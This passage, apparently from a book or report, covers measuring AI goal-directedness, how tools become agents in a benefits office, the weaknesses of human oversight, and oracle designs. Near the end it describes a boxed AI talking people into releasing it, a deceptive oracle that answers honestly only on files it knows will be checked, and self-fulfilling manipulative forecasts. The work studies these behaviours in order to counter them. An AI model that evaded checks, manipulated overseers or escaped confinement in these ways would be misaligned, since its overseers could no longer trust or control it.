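Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly. For example, agents must always make the best available choice, and experimenters must be able to change every part of the system's world in ways that it can respond to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the procedure gives different answers for the same mouse depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. It finds an agent only if the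 diagram includes separate variables for things like the slipperiness of the ice, and the method doesn't specify when to include them.

### Scoring choices against a random guess

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a number to a yes-or-no verdict. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's choices better than a random guess would:

1. Choose a utility function *U*, which is the goal to test for.
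2. Predict the system's choices on the assumption that it pursues *U* with a certain level of skill, and assume nothing else about it.
3. Find the level of skill that makes these predictions most accurate.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that treats all options as equally likely.

For a single decision, the prediction in step 2 has the form

p<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

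where *d* is an option, *s* is the information available to the system, E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the utility to expect from that option, and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. The number β stands for skill. At zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The score is then

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> average of [ln p<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of options and the average is over the choices that the system actually makes. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

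Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each side 50% scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative and steady avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

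MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a windy grid of 40 squares, where a program had to reach a target without going over a cliff. The best strategy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square but only 16.8 when it was three squares wide, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. They then had a computer search for the utility function that best fit the program's behavior. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 for every width, because the program always headed for the nearest target squares.

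A search like this could help when an auditor suspects a hidden aim but doesn't know what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' tastes. The auditor would need to run the system in its environment or a simulation, because case files alone aren't enough. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

### The rule engine's perfect score

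Suppose we test the rule engine for the goal "match the rule", with a utility of 1 when a decision follows the residence rule and 0 when it doesn't. The engine always follows the rule, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69, on every yes-or-no decision, the same as a mouse that never misses the cheese. A program that refuses everyone gets the same score for the goal "refuse everyone".

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the utility function can be chosen freely, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the top score for a goal about its own actions. They avoid this by considering only goals about the results of a system's actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

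The remedy excludes some systems. For example, if nobody reads the risk model's scores, they can't affect overpayments, so the model's MEG for reducing overpayments is zero. But the remedy alone doesn't exclude the rule engine.

Suppose the goal is now "pay entitled families and nobody else". Half the records list the child as living in the country and half as living abroad, and 95% of each group are correct. The engine can't detect which records are wrong, so its best option is to pay the first group and refuse the second. It does so and scores 0.69 again. Then a fault in a municipal database marks large numbers of resident children as living abroad, until 95% of the families in the second group are entitled too. The engine still refuses that group, so it now makes the better choice for half the claims and the worse choice for the other half, and no value of β predicts its decisions better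 than a coin toss.

| MEG of the rule engine, per decision | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Match the rule" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Pay entitled families and nobody else" | 0.69 | 0 |

A system that had the second goal and knew about the fault would have paid both groups and kept its score of 0.69. The only "goal" that still fits the engine's behavior is a restatement of its code. The engine scored high before the fault because the people who designed its rule wanted to pay entitled families.

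Auditors need to combine the score with an experiment like Kenton and colleagues'. MacDermott and colleagues agree that their measure can change with circumstances, and suggest that measuring again after deliberate changes might separate true goals from apparent ones, but they leave this to later work. A system that pursues a goal can also score low if the auditor measures the wrong outcome. For example, a language model that had learned to please its supervisors might score low on overpayments and very high on the number of favourable reviews.

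### When the staff do the adapting

The risk model gives the same file the same score until staff retrain it each January. Suppose the legislature bars the office from recovering debts more than a year old. The model keeps flagging old files that can no longer bring in money. In January the staff notice, remove the old debts from the training data and retrain the model, and the new model flags recent claims instead.

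The model fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but passes it together with its staff. They reach the same conclusion about a thermostat and its designers. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

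Retraining can look like adaptation even when nothing is pursuing a goal. In the earlier loan example, the bank's model settled on 75%, but it would have settled on 70% if interest had no effect on defaults. The model therefore changes when the effects of its predictions change, even though ordinary retraining never compares predictions by their effects. Kenton and colleagues warn that their method can produce false positives when its assumptions fail. In this case an auditor could check where the model settles, because a system that was steering borrowers to make them predictable would have moved to 83.3%.

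### Can an office be an agent?

If the system that adapts includes the staff, the agent may be the office. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has some motivation about how they should be, and can act on the two together. A well-organised group can do all three by keeping records, adopting targets and following procedures for acting on them.

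List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that "the office wants" is only shorthand for what most of its members want. Suppose a three-person board penalises a claimant only if she earned too much and also received the letter explaining the limit.

| | Earned too much? | Received the letter? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
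| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the penalty that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few modest requirements can always avoid such contradictions. To stay consistent, the board might vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the result. It would then impose a penalty that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question can't always be inferred from its members' judgments on that question, so it can make sense to treat the group as having views of its own.

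Robodebt is a rough test of whether an office adapts and what it adapts to. The averaging continued through years of warnings about false debts and stopped only after the Solicitor-General's legal advice. One would expect this from an office pursuing savings rather than accurate payments. But nobody ran a controlled experiment, and the government was also facing two court cases. Some officials kept the legal advice from others, so it is hard to say what the office as a whole knew.

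Automated administration may not be safe just because the software has no goals, since the office that runs the software may have them. An office with a savings target can look for another way to save when someone blocks the first, and it can use software with no goals to do so.

### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues think that a choice of this kind is unavoidable. They take a standard account in which an agent has four properties, and argue that each depends on a decision by the observer. Together, these decisions make up a "reference frame":

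- **A boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings. But someone studying a person with a stick could count the stick as part of the person or not, and an auditor could examine the risk model or the whole office.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't acting. Whether a causal model shows that something originates its own actions depends on which variables the modeller includes.
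- **A goal.** Since some goal fits every behaviour, the observer needs a principle for ruling out the silly ones.
- **Adaptation.** The rule engine adapts in the sense that different records get different decisions. It doesn't adapt in the sense that the same record always gets the same one.

Abel and colleagues argue that the question "is this system an agent?" has no answer until somebody specifies the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they haven't defined frames precisely or proved the claim.

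Where to draw the boundary should depend on what the answer will be used for. An official who wants to know whether a program will resist being switched off should draw it around the program, because that is what the official would switch off. A court or a parliament trying to end an unlawful scheme should draw it around the department. Abel and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing frames, although they mention predictive usefulness, Dennett's standard, as one candidate.

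Suppliers can also use the choice of frame to their advantage. A company that describes only the model, and leaves out the scaffold that sends the letters, can truthfully tell a regulator that its model only produces text. A buyer can prevent this by asking for tests of the whole system as the office will run it.

### Measuring language models

An immediate problem in testing language models is telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability. A model that fails to reduce overpayments may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be bad at arithmetic. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal. It tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks.

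An invented example shows why the calculation has to include ability. Suppose a model can identify the incorrect entry in a benefit file 90% of the time when asked directly, and can write a suitable letter 90% of the time when told which entry is incorrect. If it used both abilities fully, it should resolve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the files. If it resolves only 54%, it achieves about two-thirds of what its abilities allow. A weaker model that does each step correctly 60% of the time and resolves 36% of the files is using its abilities fully, even though it resolves fewer files.

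By this standard, most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The result suggests that a capable system doesn't always use its full capability on its assigned task. That is mildly reassuring if the worry is single-minded pursuit of a target, but a drawback for an office that wants careful work. The models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the finding may not hold for the systems an office would buy now.

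*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a second experiment, in which researchers first checked that a language-model agent had the basic skills for its tasks. They then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals, including some that were only steps towards others. The agent coped with these intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally hard. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

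The first two findings are what one would expect from a system that chooses actions for their effects, since a memorised routine would probably fail when its surroundings changed. The last finding is a problem for a benefits office, because its files contain many things that look like goals. A sentence in a claimant's letter or a savings figure in an old memo might lead the agent to depart from its instructions.

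The researchers also used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to check whether information about the goal was present before and after the model reasoned about the task. MacDermott and colleagues expect that such methods could eventually reveal which outcomes a system is pursuing, even in untested circumstances, but they say the research is in its infancy. Finding a goal's location with a probe also doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

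An office that wanted to test its own language model could start by running it on the invented families, 50 times with suspensions that lower overpayments and 50 times with suspensions that raise them. If the model suspended payments just as often in both sets, the office would need to ask it what suspensions do in the second set. A wrong answer would mean that the model hadn't understood the change, so the office still wouldn't know whether it had a goal. A right answer would mean that the model had kept suspending payments despite recognizing that this raised overpayments.

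## How an administrative tool becomes an agent by degrees

A test for goals describes a system as it runs on the day of the test. An office can later change the result by connecting a score to its mailing system or giving a language model a savings target, without buying anything new. Two groups of researchers have proposed scales for describing such changes by degree.

### Two scales of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to say where agency begins. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

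- **Underspecification** is how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

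A search engine leaves a researcher to choose the papers, read them and write the review. A system that takes a topic and returns a finished review is more agentic, although the task is the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions with numbered levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy (A)** is how much a system does without outside direction. At A.1 it automates one task, at A.3 it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.
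- **Efficacy (E)** combines how much a system can change with where it acts. The place can be a simulation, a "mediated" environment that it affects only through people, or the physical world. A system with few actions scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in the physical world.
- **Goal complexity (GC)** runs from no goal at all, through a single goal pursued directly, to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. At GC.5 it can generate goals of its own.
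- **Generality (G)** runs from a single speciality to every kind of human cognitive task.

"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates a Waymo self-driving car at level 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and level 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, gets level 2 for autonomy and efficacy, and level 3 for goal complexity and generality. The car acts more directly and the chatbot covers more subjects, so a single score for "agency" would hide these differences.

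### One benefits office, five versions

Consider an office that could run any of these systems:

- The **rule engine** pays or refuses ordinary claims by itself and passes unusual ones to officials.
- The **advisory score** estimates the chance of an overpayment, and a caseworker reads it.
- The **letter-sending score** is the same model, but every family that scores above 0.8 automatically gets a letter demanding documents.
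- The **drafting model** is a language model that fetches a family's records and drafts a decision for an official to sign.
- The **savings agent** is a language model told to cut overpayments by 10%. It picks its own steps, carries them out and keeps a memory of what it has tried.

Neither paper rates benefits software, so the ratings here are estimates. On Chan and colleagues' characteristics, they come out roughly as follows.

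| | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | None | High | Low | None |
| Advisory score | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Letter-sending score | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Drafting model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Savings agent | High | High | High | High |

The two scores are rated "low" rather than "none" for goal-directedness because engineers trained them to reduce a measurable error, though they pursue no goal when they run. They are rated "low" for planning because a prediction about next year's overpayments extends some way into the future.

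| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | A.4 | E.3 | GC.0 | G.1 |
| Advisory score | A.1 | E.2 | GC.0 | G.1 |
| Letter-sending score | A.2 | E.3 | GC.0 | G.1 |
| Drafting model | A.3 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| Savings agent | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 |

Some of these numbers are debatable. The rule engine gets the same autonomy level as the Waymo car because it handles ordinary claims from start to finish, but someone could reasonably give it A.1 because it does one narrow and predictable task.

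Efficacy is harder to rate, because none of the three environments fits a program that changes official records directly. When the program suspends a payment, the money stops without any person having to act, yet a payment isn't a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faced the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate other software. They gave it E.3, partly because it could act through that software, and the rule engine and the letters are rated on the same basis above.

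### Authority without a goal, and a goal without authority

The advisory score and the letter-sending score come from the same unchanged model. Connecting that model to the mailing system raises its directness from low to high but doesn't change its goal-directedness. The planner that recommended making appeals harder in an earlier example is the reverse case, because it compared plans by their predicted effect on overpayments but couldn't carry any of them out.

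| | Cannot act by itself | Can act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does not search for an outcome | Advisory score | Rule engine, letter-sending score |
| Searches for an outcome | Advisory planner | Savings agent |

The drafting model doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. It may choose to fetch a tax record because the record will help it finish the draft, so it has a small goal. But that goal is to complete the document, and it would write the document the same way whether or not the decision saved money.

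Software with authority but no goal can do a lot of damage quickly. Suppose the office scores 200,000 families and means to demand documents from the 1% who score above 0.8, which is 2,000 families. If a technician types the threshold as 0.08 and 15% of families score above that, 30,000 get the demand. The software won't stop when the letters turn out to be useless, but it also won't do anything to prevent someone from correcting the threshold. A daily limit on mailings and a day's delay before posting would stop most of the mistaken letters.

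Those precautions wouldn't help with the advisory planner, which sends no letters. The danger is in its plan, so the office has to check the target, the data and the list of things the planner may change. The savings agent needs both kinds of precaution.

Causing harm directly doesn't make a system an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) correctly notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agentic systems can cause harm directly, but the letter-sending score also causes harm directly. Chan and colleagues make a similar point with factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator and which they regard as autonomous but not agents. Factory robots affect only the product they are making, however, whereas the letter-sending score has wider effects even though it isn't an agent either.

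### How often officials overrule software

Only an official's approval keeps the advisory score and the drafting model from acting directly. Laws rely heavily on this safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policy documents and found that 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the term.

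Poland tried such an arrangement from 2014 to 2019. A computer used 24 questions, on subjects such as age, education and willingness to move, to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile were offered very little in practice. Job-centre staff could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics showed they did so in just under 1 case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most staff lacked the time to consider each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned the decision.

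Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that staff corrected the software less than 4% of the time. Staff had to justify a decision only if they disagreed with the software, which made agreeing easier. But some caseworkers changed the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, so the correction rate understates their influence.

With the budget in mind, the ministry tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. This was the formula's main peculiarity, and even a careful caseworker couldn't have found it by looking at one person's file. The ministry later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and its own documents estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

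American judges behave very differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score given to judges making pretrial release decisions, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The review found no sign that judges rely too heavily on such scores, and in one study the scores' influence shrank over time.

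The officials' jobs probably explain much of the contrast. A judge is independent and expects to make up their own mind, whereas a Polish clerk had a queue of people to serve and a supervisor to answer to. If so, most benefits offices are closer to the job centre than to the court. Also, nearly all the research on judges comes from the United States, and it covers only a few risk scores.

### Why the override rate can mislead

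Guidance from European and British data-protection authorities warns that if officials agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible warning against rubber-stamping, but a high rate of disagreement can be worse. Take two officials who each review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Drafts overruled | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts overruled | Errors at the end |
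|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who rarely disagrees | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Official who often disagrees | 300 | 30 | 270 | 290 |

Judged by override rate, the official who disagrees with the software 1% of the time seems to approve its decisions without checking them, while the one who disagrees more often seems conscientious. The second official catches more of the software's mistakes but also introduces 270 new ones.

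*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence that judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendations to release people, which leads to more detention, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. It concludes that people usually make decisions worse when they overrule algorithms. It also reports an exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of the algorithm's errors.

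Later research helps explain why some overrides work better than others. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the score left out. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of whether the person would misbehave.

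Officials may also save their overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the standard rule only a limited number of times. In the simplest case she has one override left and two decisions to make. She should use it now only if the gain is at least as large as the gain she can expect from keeping it:

threshold = P(the next case offers a gain) × average gain when it does

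If half of all cases offer a gain, and the average gain is 10 more weeks in stable housing, the threshold is 5 weeks. She would let a decision stand even if she knew it gave a family 4 fewer weeks in stable housing. An auditor might take this for blind trust in the software.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They inferred the caseworkers' usual rule from past decisions and treated departures from it as overrides. When people had recently left a type of housing and freed places, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. Caseworkers also overrode the rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing schedules could explain that. The study shows that discretion depends on what is available that week, but it doesn't show how people respond to software, because the caseworkers weren't overruling a computer.

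### When approval no longer separates advice from action

The share of wrong recommendations that officials stop is a better measure than the override rate. The software is giving advice if officials stop most of them, but if they stop almost none, its recommendations take effect much as the letter-sending score's do, only a little later. An office could estimate this share by adding drafts with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many come back corrected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers with known-wrong cases, which could also be used for this test.

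Several things can bring the share close to zero, most obviously lack of time. Five officials who each spend seven hours a day on drafts have just over 5 minutes for each of 400 drafts. If the office speeds up the drafting model to produce 4,000 a day, they have about 32 seconds for each. Effort matters even when there is enough time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

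Officials also need information that the software didn't select. The drafting model both fetches the records and writes the decision, so an official who reads only the draft can't tell that the model left out a payslip. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can redirect a person's attention and confidence even when that person remains responsible for the final decision. The law can provide some protection. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on algorithmic advice in child protection. Agencies in that setting need supporting evidence from outside the algorithm before they may investigate a report of maltreatment, so officials can't just approve the score.

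Approval is also meaningless if the official has no power to refuse, like the Australian aged-care assessors, or if refusing would harm their career. It does little if the harm comes before the review, as when the office suspends a family's benefit while they wait.

An official can also approve the savings agent's plan without approving each step. If the official approves a plan to "contact families whose records conflict", the agent then chooses 3,000 families, writes 3,000 letters and decides what to do about each reply. To approve every step, the official would need to do much of the work that the office bought the agent to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "on the loop", who step in when something looks wrong, and those "over the loop", who only set objectives and review overall results. When an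 office moves from the drafting model to the savings agent, its officials usually stop approving each decision, even if their job titles stay the same.

Even excellent approval limits only what the agent can do and leaves its goal in place.

### The pressure to remove the official

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users and engineers will keep giving tools more agency because agents are cheaper and learn better.

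As software gets faster, an office gives up more potential output by keeping an official in the process. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only some of its steps speed up. If one step takes half the total time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. In a benefits office, the software might take 2 minutes on a file and the official 8. Software that is 100 times faster would reduce the total from 10 minutes to 8.02, so the office could handle only about 25% more files. If the office removed the official instead, it could handle five times as many files with the old software and 500 times as many with the new.

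People can also become the less reliable part of the system. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person plays together with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a clear winner, whereas an office that measures only overpayments can't tell whether an official who slows things down is making mistakes or preventing them.

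The argument about learning is that a system that can choose its data learns faster than one that takes whatever it gets. Suppose an office sorts 1,000 claims by income, and its software miscalculates every claim above some unknown level. A system that picks each audit after seeing the last result can find the boundary in 10 audits by checking the middle claim, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Ten random audits would, on average, narrow the boundary only to a range of about 180 claims.

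This advantage is real, but Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on. A program can choose the next claim to audit with no aim beyond finding the boundary, and the office can limit it to 10 audits. Learning well therefore requires some choices, but not the savings agent's freedom to write to families and suspend their payments.

Chan and colleagues add that an agent may find better solutions because nobody specifies the method. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that confused observers and helped AlphaGo win. The same freedom would let a savings agent find the plan to make appeals harder. They also list prestige, military rivalry and weak regulation as reasons to expect more agentic systems.

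Some of these pressures are weaker in government. A family can't take its child-benefit claim to a faster competitor, and a law may require an official to decide. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents. But ministers still compare costs per decision, and suppliers that have built agents for companies have a strong incentive to offer them to public bodies too.

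### Plans that use the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a stranger route, in which a tool's own advice turns it into an agent. Suppose managers ask a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer and faster than their staff. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

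A mundane version of this could easily happen in a benefits office. Its planner finds 1,000 overpayments a month, and each costs the office €40 for every week before a letter goes out. Officials take three weeks to approve the letters. When asked how to save money, the planner calculates that sending them without approval would save 1,000 × €40 × 3, or €120,000 a month, and ranks this option first. It does so because its figures include the cost of waiting but nothing the officials achieve in those three weeks, not because it wants to send letters.

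Armstrong goes too far when he says that such a tool would be "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent. A program can rank a plan first without doing anything to get it adopted. One reader of his post objected that a person who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Another thought the argument depended on the tool being able to model changes to itself. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't prevent the plan from being dangerous. He also conceded that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

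The office can easily defend against this by barring the planner from proposing changes to its own permissions. That works only if officials don't think of changing those permissions themselves, and €120,000 a month gives them a good reason to.

### Many bounded services

Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services partly answers these pressures. He accepts that people will automate nearly everything, including AI research, but denies that this requires a single agent with long-term goals. A service can do a bounded task with a fixed amount of time and computing power, deliver the result and stop. It can act on the world, as the letter-sending score does, without having any goal for what happens next month. An office could then remove the official from routine steps and gain most of the speed that Gwern describes, while people still chose the aims.

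The usual objection is that services can add up to an agent. Suppose the benefits office buys four services. The first measures how much last month's letters and suspensions each reduced overpayments, the second uses those results to propose this month's mix, the third writes the letters, and the fourth sends them and applies the suspensions. Each service stops when its task is done, but if someone schedules all four to run in sequence every month, the chain adjusts its actions according to their results. If suspensions begin to raise overpayments, the next month's mix will contain fewer of them. The chain is therefore an agent under the test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, even though none of the four services passes that test on its own.

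This doesn't defeat Drexler's proposal, because an office can take such a chain apart more easily than a single model. An official who sets the monthly mix breaks the loop at one visible point, without having to understand the inside of a neural network. But someone has to be responsible for what the services do together, because the office can be running an agent even if four suppliers have each correctly certified their own product as a tool.

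### How the predictions of 2012 turned out

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to look like Google Maps, which scores options and displays them. The first widely used language models were rather like this. ChatGPT-3.5 answered questions and couldn't do anything online without a person. Nobody had given it a utility function to maximise in the world, so Karnofsky was right that very useful AI need not begin as an agent.

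He was less successful at forecasting what people would do next, and Yudkowsky's remark that most software acts without asking anyone was a better guide to the market. By 2023 a program called AutoGPT was chaining together calls to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to carry out whole tasks on a user's computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that large software companies have since moved quickly to build agents, and that one of them, Salesforce, aimed for a billion agents by the end of 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents that were able to break into Hugging Face.

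Karnofsky's technical claim, that programmers can nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out, has held up better. Developers turned language models into agents largely by adding a scaffold. An office can leave the scaffold out, or let it read records but not change them. The drafting model and the savings agent could run on the same language model. Karnofsky also hoped that a tool could help enough with safety research to make earlier theories of safe agents unnecessary, but this remains unproven.

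Gwern foresaw the move from tools towards agents but expected agency to come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Gwern thought the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Drexler's forecast is the hardest to judge, because companies do sell AI as a service that answers one request at a time, but a single general model often does work that he would have divided among many specialised ones.

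The evidence on officials doesn't yet cover these products. The Polish formula added up points and the American judges saw risk scores, so neither case shows how well caseworkers would supervise a language model that chooses its own steps. The housing-subsidy assistant that Wuttke and colleagues describe doesn't show this either.

A reader of Armstrong's post asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A benefits office might start in March with officials signing every decision that a model drafts. In June, with the queue growing, the manager lets the simplest decisions go out unsigned. In September she gives the model a memory so that it stops asking families for documents they have already sent. In December the finance ministry wants savings, so she instructs the model to cut overpayments by 10% by whatever lawful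 steps it finds most effective. The system gained authority to act in June and a savings goal in December. If the office reviews its software only when it signs a new contract, it will not have reviewed either change.

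## Predictors designed to have no goals

The benefits office that gave its drafting model more authority in June and a savings target in December did not plan to run an agent. Some researchers have tried to design systems that remain without goals however capable they become. Their designs start from AI that only answers questions.

### AI in a box

An "oracle" is an AI system confined to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea at length in 2012, and a shorter related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the main argument for it. Anyone who builds an AI to act by itself has to give it values, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would all choose different ones. But they could agree that a safe oracle should stay confined and answer accurately. This specification is far shorter than a set of values to act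 on, so it should be easier to meet.

Text alone can still persuade people, however. The paper describes experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. He succeeded in three out of five attempts, even though the other person would receive $10 for refusing. The paper therefore suggests further precautions, such as allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or resetting the oracle after every question so that it can't carry out a long plan. People could also check a random sample of its answers, provided they choose the sample after the oracle has answered. If an office announced in advance which files it would check, a deceptive oracle could be truthful about those and lie about the rest.

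These precautions are meant for an oracle that might be trying to escape. But a forecast can influence events even if the predictor that makes it has no goals.

### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose a city sets up a hardship fund for 10,000 households and publishes a forecast of what percentage will claim this week. If the forecast is below 50%, people expect the money to last, and 10% claim. If it is 50% or higher, they worry that the fund will run out, and 90% claim.

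| Published forecast | Households that claim | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none |
| 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | none |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. But the choice determines whether 1,000 or 9,000 households turn up. Repeated retraining, as in the earlier loan example, would settle on one of the two forecasts depending on where it started. A system with a hidden preference for busy weeks could publish 90% every time without ever being wrong, and nobody could detect the preference from its record.

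### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the reward for influencing people. They assume the worst about the oracle: it is extremely intelligent, it wants reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. The oracle produces an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
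2. Usually people do. In that case the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before they see the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols,

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the answer and *F* is the real outcome. *I* is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. *S* is a scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. The oracle earns a reward only in the unread cases, so its best answer is what would happen if nobody read it. It gains nothing from an answer that manipulates its readers.

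If 30% of households would claim when the city publishes nothing, the counterfactual oracle predicts 30%, so it no longer has a choice between 10% and 90%. But if the city then publishes that forecast, only 10% of households claim, and it is wrong by 20 points.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6, while a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from predictions nobody saw, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the ones people saw.

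Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked always intended to read it. This is a real drawback for a manager deciding how many staff to put on the counters, but it matters much less when the office wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prove the prediction wrong. An office that asks which families will fall behind with the rent, for example, wants to know what would happen if it did nothing.

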